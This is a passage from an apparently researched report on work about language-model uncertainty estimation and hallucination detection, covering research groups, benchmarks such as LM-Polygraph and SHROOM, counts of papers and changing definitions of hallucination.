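| Bürger and colleagues | Heidelberg, Weizmann Institute | Jul 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | Weights |
| Orgad and colleagues | Technion, Google Research, Apple | Oct 2024 | ICLR 2025 | Weights |

TACL and TMLR are journals. ACL, EMNLP and NAACL are conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and "Findings" is a companion volume to their main proceedings. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are general machine-learning conferences, and COLM is a newer conference on language models. HKUST is the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

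Papers whose methods used hidden states appeared mostly at machine-learning conferences, while three of the four 2023 papers whose methods needed only text appeared at ACL venues. Someone who followed only one set of conferences would have had an unbalanced view of the field.

### Groups and the ties between them

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had access to the internals of large models that were closed to everyone else. Neither submitted its main paper on this topic to a conference. OpenAI had a smaller part. It supplied GPT-3, and its researcher Jacob Hilton co-wrote two of the papers with Lin and Evans, who were at Oxford.

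Semantic entropy came from a different Oxford group, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML), led by Yarin Gal. The University of Oxford announced the *Nature* paper in *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, which describes Gal as Director of Research at the UK government's AI Safety Institute. It also says that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, partly funded the study. Neither tie shows that the government commissioned or used the method. Sebastian Farquhar, the *Nature* paper's first author, was also first author of Google DeepMind's critique of CCS.

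*SelfCheckGPT* came from Cambridge, where Mark Gales's speech group had worked on uncertainty for years. In 2021, Gales and his former student Andrey Malinin proposed calculating entropy over whole sampled answers. Kuhn and colleagues later modified this measure by grouping the answers by meaning.

Much of the research on declining to answer came from mainland China and Hong Kong. Xipeng Qiu of Fudan University co-wrote the SelfAware paper, *Alignment for Honesty* and *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, so these three papers are not fully independent, although their first authors differ. *R-Tuning* came from HKUST and the University of Illinois. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon co-wrote both *Alignment for Honesty* and Jiang's study of calibration, the earliest paper in the table.

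Researchers at the Technion, in Israel, and Google Research wrote the study of new facts in training, the study of exact answer tokens and *Inside-Out*. Zorik Gekhman and Roi Reichart co-wrote all three.

The last cluster formed around the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. It contributed mainly tools and comparisons, but it also developed a method called claim conditioned probability, which MBZUAI's *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations* (2024) describes. The method replaces words in a claim with the model's other likely choices and checks whether the meaning changes, so it ignores uncertainty between "big" and "large" but counts uncertainty between two dates. MBZUAI overstates the method's novelty by calling it the first to use only the model that generates the text, because P(True) also has the model evaluate its own answer, and the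 new method needs a separate entailment model to compare meanings.

### Shared tools and meeting places

By 2024, researchers had dozens of scores of uncertainty but few fair comparisons between them. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues call the research fragmented, "with many non-comparable and concurrent studies". Their benchmark is built on LM-Polygraph, a free software toolkit that the group around MBZUAI released in 2023. The benchmark came out in TACL in March 2025, nine months after submission.

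LM-Polygraph standardized the code, so a newcomer can run all 29 methods listed in the benchmark paper on the same answers. These include semantic entropy, P(True) and two of Tian's prompts for stated confidence. The benchmark also standardized the tasks. It uses seven datasets for question answering, translation and summarization, and has models write biographies in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

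Its third contribution was a common measure. AUROC requires someone to label every answer right or wrong, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers chose the cutoff arbitrarily when they derived these labels from a quality score. They prefer the prediction rejection ratio, which Malinin, Gales and others at Cambridge had introduced in 2017. It removes answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the average quality of the rest. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

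PRR = (A of the method − A of random removal) / (A of perfect removal − A of random removal)

If random removal gives an area of 0.70, perfect removal 0.90 and the method 0.80, the ratio is 0.5, so the method achieves half of the possible improvement. A negative ratio means the method does worse than random removal.

A side-by-side comparison of the methods showed that the best one depends on the length of the answer. The table gives average ratios for two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The "Agreement among samples" score uses an entailment model to compare every sampled answer with every other.

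| Score | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 211 or more characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

The simplest score works best for very short answers. Vashurin and colleagues point out that many papers had left it out of their comparisons, which made more elaborate methods look better than they were. Their benchmark also leaves something out: it includes methods that check whether a hidden state resembles those seen in training, but not probes trained on right and wrong answers, like those of Azaria and Mitchell.

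Shelmanov, Panov and colleagues presented the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* at the 2025 ACL conference in Vienna. They describe it as the first systematic introduction to the subject for text generation. It brings together previously scattered methods, including supervised probes on hidden states and attention, and has exercises that use LM-Polygraph. All six presenters also helped create the LM-Polygraph benchmark, so a single group has had a large influence on what counts as a standard method.

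UncertaiNLP, a workshop on uncertainty in language processing, first met at a European ACL conference in March 2024 and again at EMNLP in November 2025. It gave researchers studying calibration, ambiguity and disagreement between annotators a regular place to publish, though it did not set a common task or measure.

The SHROOM competition (the "shared-task on hallucinations and related observable overgeneration mistakes") standardized labels. In 2024, it gave every team the same outputs from systems that translated text, paraphrased it or defined words, and five people labeled each output. Only one of the two tracks let teams use the model that had produced the text. Teams also submitted a probability that each output contained a hallucination, which the organizers compared with the share of annotators who saw one. The 2025 edition covered 14 languages and asked teams to mark the hallucinated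 words. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, still cites the 2024 task. However, SHROOM mostly tests the ability to judge whether a text is supported by its input, which is a different skill from recognizing gaps in one's own knowledge.

Researchers tried to standardize the vocabulary through surveys. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) claims to be the first comprehensive overview and divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source text, and extrinsic ones, which the source cannot confirm. Several more surveys followed in 2024. One covered ways to reduce hallucinations, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* covered what a model can answer, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination* covered hallucinations in text, images, video and audio. Each organized the field differently,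 so the surveys made the literature easier to find but did not give it one set of terms.

### Counting the papers

The largest count comes from Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs* (short for "limitations of large language models"). They collected nearly 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, about 18,600 from ACL venues and ICLR and the rest from arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science.

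Kostikova and colleagues used a keyword filter to narrow their collection to 64,110 papers. Llama 3.1 70B then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed the limitations of language models, and the researchers kept the 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher. On 445 papers that people had also rated, the model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.74 versus 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

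They sorted these papers by topic using two methods, one that gives each paper a single topic and another that allows several. The table shows each topic as a percentage of all language-model papers that year. The "conferences" rows cover ICLR and the ACL venues, including TACL.

| Topic | Source and sorting method | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Conferences, single topic | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
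| Hallucination | Conferences, several topics | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Hallucination | arXiv, several topics | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Uncertainty | Conferences, single topic | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Overconfidence | arXiv, several topics | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The shares rise in every row, although their size depends heavily on the sorting method. Language model research as a whole was also growing quickly, so the number of papers grew faster than these shares. If the conference shares apply to the papers that passed the keyword filter, the number of papers on hallucination rose from about 40 in 2022 to 350 in 2024, and the number on uncertainty rose from about 8 to about 140. A paper can count toward several topics.

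Uncertainty also grew as a share of conference papers on limitations, from 5–6% in mid-2022 to over 10% in late 2024. This was the only statistically significant increase at these venues by the single-topic method. Research on hallucination increased significantly on arXiv by the single-topic method but not by the other.

The survey reports that hallucination's share on arXiv grew by 867% in 2023 according to the single-topic method and by 223% according to the other. The higher figure is misleading because it appears to include the growth of language-model research as a whole. The single-topic shares for 2024 add up to only about 7%, but papers on limitations approached 30% of language-model papers by the end of that year, so Kostikova and colleagues seem to have divided by all arXiv papers, most of which have nothing to do with language models.

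The topic labels also describe their papers only loosely. The most common keyword in the uncertainty group is "prompt", which appears in 25% of its papers, while "uncertainty" and "calibration" each appear in 7%. Many of these papers are probably about models that change their answers when a prompt changes slightly. Kostikova and colleagues found that the most similar topic from the other method was about editing a model's knowledge, and the two topics shared under 9% of their combined papers.

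The survey's coverage is also uneven. It starts in 2022, and the conference figures leave out workshops, software demonstrations, tutorials and shared tasks. Papers from UncertaiNLP and SHROOM therefore count only if they also appeared on arXiv, as do papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Because the survey looks for limitations stated in abstracts, it may also miss papers that present self-knowledge as an ability, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

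A smaller count starts earlier and ends later. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) lists 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at ACL, EMNLP, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. The totals by conference year are about 1, 3, 13, 28 and 46. This count includes few irrelevant papers, but it omits most of the papers in the first table above, whose titles refer to knowledge, confidence or truth.

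### What papers meant by hallucination

A count of papers on hallucination is hard to interpret if researchers use the word differently. Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, examined 103 publications, surveyed 171 people who work in the field, and found no agreement on the term. According to Kim and colleagues, the audit also found that the share of papers that define hallucination had fallen steadily since 2021, and that about 40% of researchers would rather call it "fabrication".

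Kim and colleagues sorted their 91 papers by definition. Splitting their list by conference year shows that the usual meaning changed.

| What the paper counts as hallucination | 2021–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Output unfaithful to a source text | 10 | 9 |
| Any factual error | 4 | 32 |
| A confident or plausible error | 3 | 29 |
| Output that contradicts itself | 0 | 4 |

Before 2024, most papers on hallucination were about whether a summary or translation matched its source. Since then, most have been about whether a statement is true. Some of the apparent growth in hallucination research therefore comes from using the same term for a new subject, and figures from the two periods do not measure the same thing.

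The definition of hallucination also determines whether expressed uncertainty matters. If the year is wrong, "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" is a hallucination under a definition that counts any factual error, but not under one that counts only confident errors. Kim and colleagues asked 24 researchers who had first-authored papers on hallucination whether the field should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart. All but one said it should, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

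Even "confabulation", which Farquhar and colleagues adopted to be more precise, now has two meanings, in papers that share an author, Gal. Farquhar and colleagues use it for an error that changes when someone asks the question again. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that a model makes without ever expressing doubt and that no rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects. If some variant brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib example is therefore a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes names the right protein. Kim and colleagues count a misconception that a model repeats every time as a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude it.

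### Sorting the methods

No one seems to have published separate yearly counts of papers on verbal, sampling and hidden-state methods. Such counts would be difficult to make because researchers disagree about how to classify the methods.

Vashurin and colleagues first divide their 29 methods by the access to the model each one needs. Nineteen are "white-box" methods, which need token probabilities or hidden states, and the other ten are "black-box" methods, which use only text. They also divide the methods by procedure, grouping P(True) and stated confidence as "reflexive" because both ask the model about itself.

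Liu and colleagues sort methods by the amount of computation and by the source of the uncertainty, which may be the question, the reasoning, the model's parameters or the prediction. They put semantic entropy and P(True) under prediction, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier under both parameters and prediction. Of the 35 entries in their overview, 22 are white-box. Stated confidence has no entry of its own.

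Kim and colleagues' classification comes closest to the division into words, samples and hidden states. Among 14 methods from 2023 to 2025, they label two as verbal, four as latent (based on internal states) and three as semantic (based on agreement among outputs), with two methods under two labels each. Six more have no uncertainty signal by their definition. Fourteen hand-picked methods cannot show a trend, and some of the labels are debatable. One method labeled verbal treats verbal uncertainty as a linear feature inside the model, and a detector that uses attention maps is among the six without a label. A yearly count based on this scheme would leave both papers out of the internal methods.

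### What researchers could open

The methods researchers could test depended on their access to models and hardware. Anthropic could train P(IK) on a large model of its own, while Kuhn and colleagues lacked the hardware to repeat that training. Farquhar and colleagues had to count answers when they tested GPT-4, because they had no access to its token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues could retrain PaLM 2, a closed Google model, because some of them worked at Google.

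Oxford's announcement blurs this distinction by listing GPT-4 among six "open-source" models. GPT-4 is closed, and the researchers tested it only on the biographies.

Access also affected which methods seemed to work. Vashurin and colleagues tested the white-box methods on models with 7 and 12 billion parameters and found that P(True) was usually no better than chance. They suggest these models may have been too small, since Kadavath and colleagues had found that P(True) improved with size. A group that can run only small models may therefore reject a method that works on large ones. But size may not fully explain the result, because a text-only version of P(True) also did clearly worse than sampling for GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, on two of the question-answering datasets.

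Some researchers studied closed models by using token probabilities from other models. Manakul and colleagues, for example, also scored GPT-3's biographies this way. Vashurin and colleagues object that this measures how surprising a text is to a model that did not write it, which biases the comparison. They instead had each open model write biographies and supply the probabilities for them, and used GPT-4 only to split the text into claims and check them.

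OpenAI later began to return some token probabilities for its chat models, and by August 2024 MBZUAI was reporting results for claim conditioned probability on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Outside groups could by then compare words, samples and some probabilities on a leading commercial model, but they still could not access its hidden states, so they had to study probes on models with public weights.
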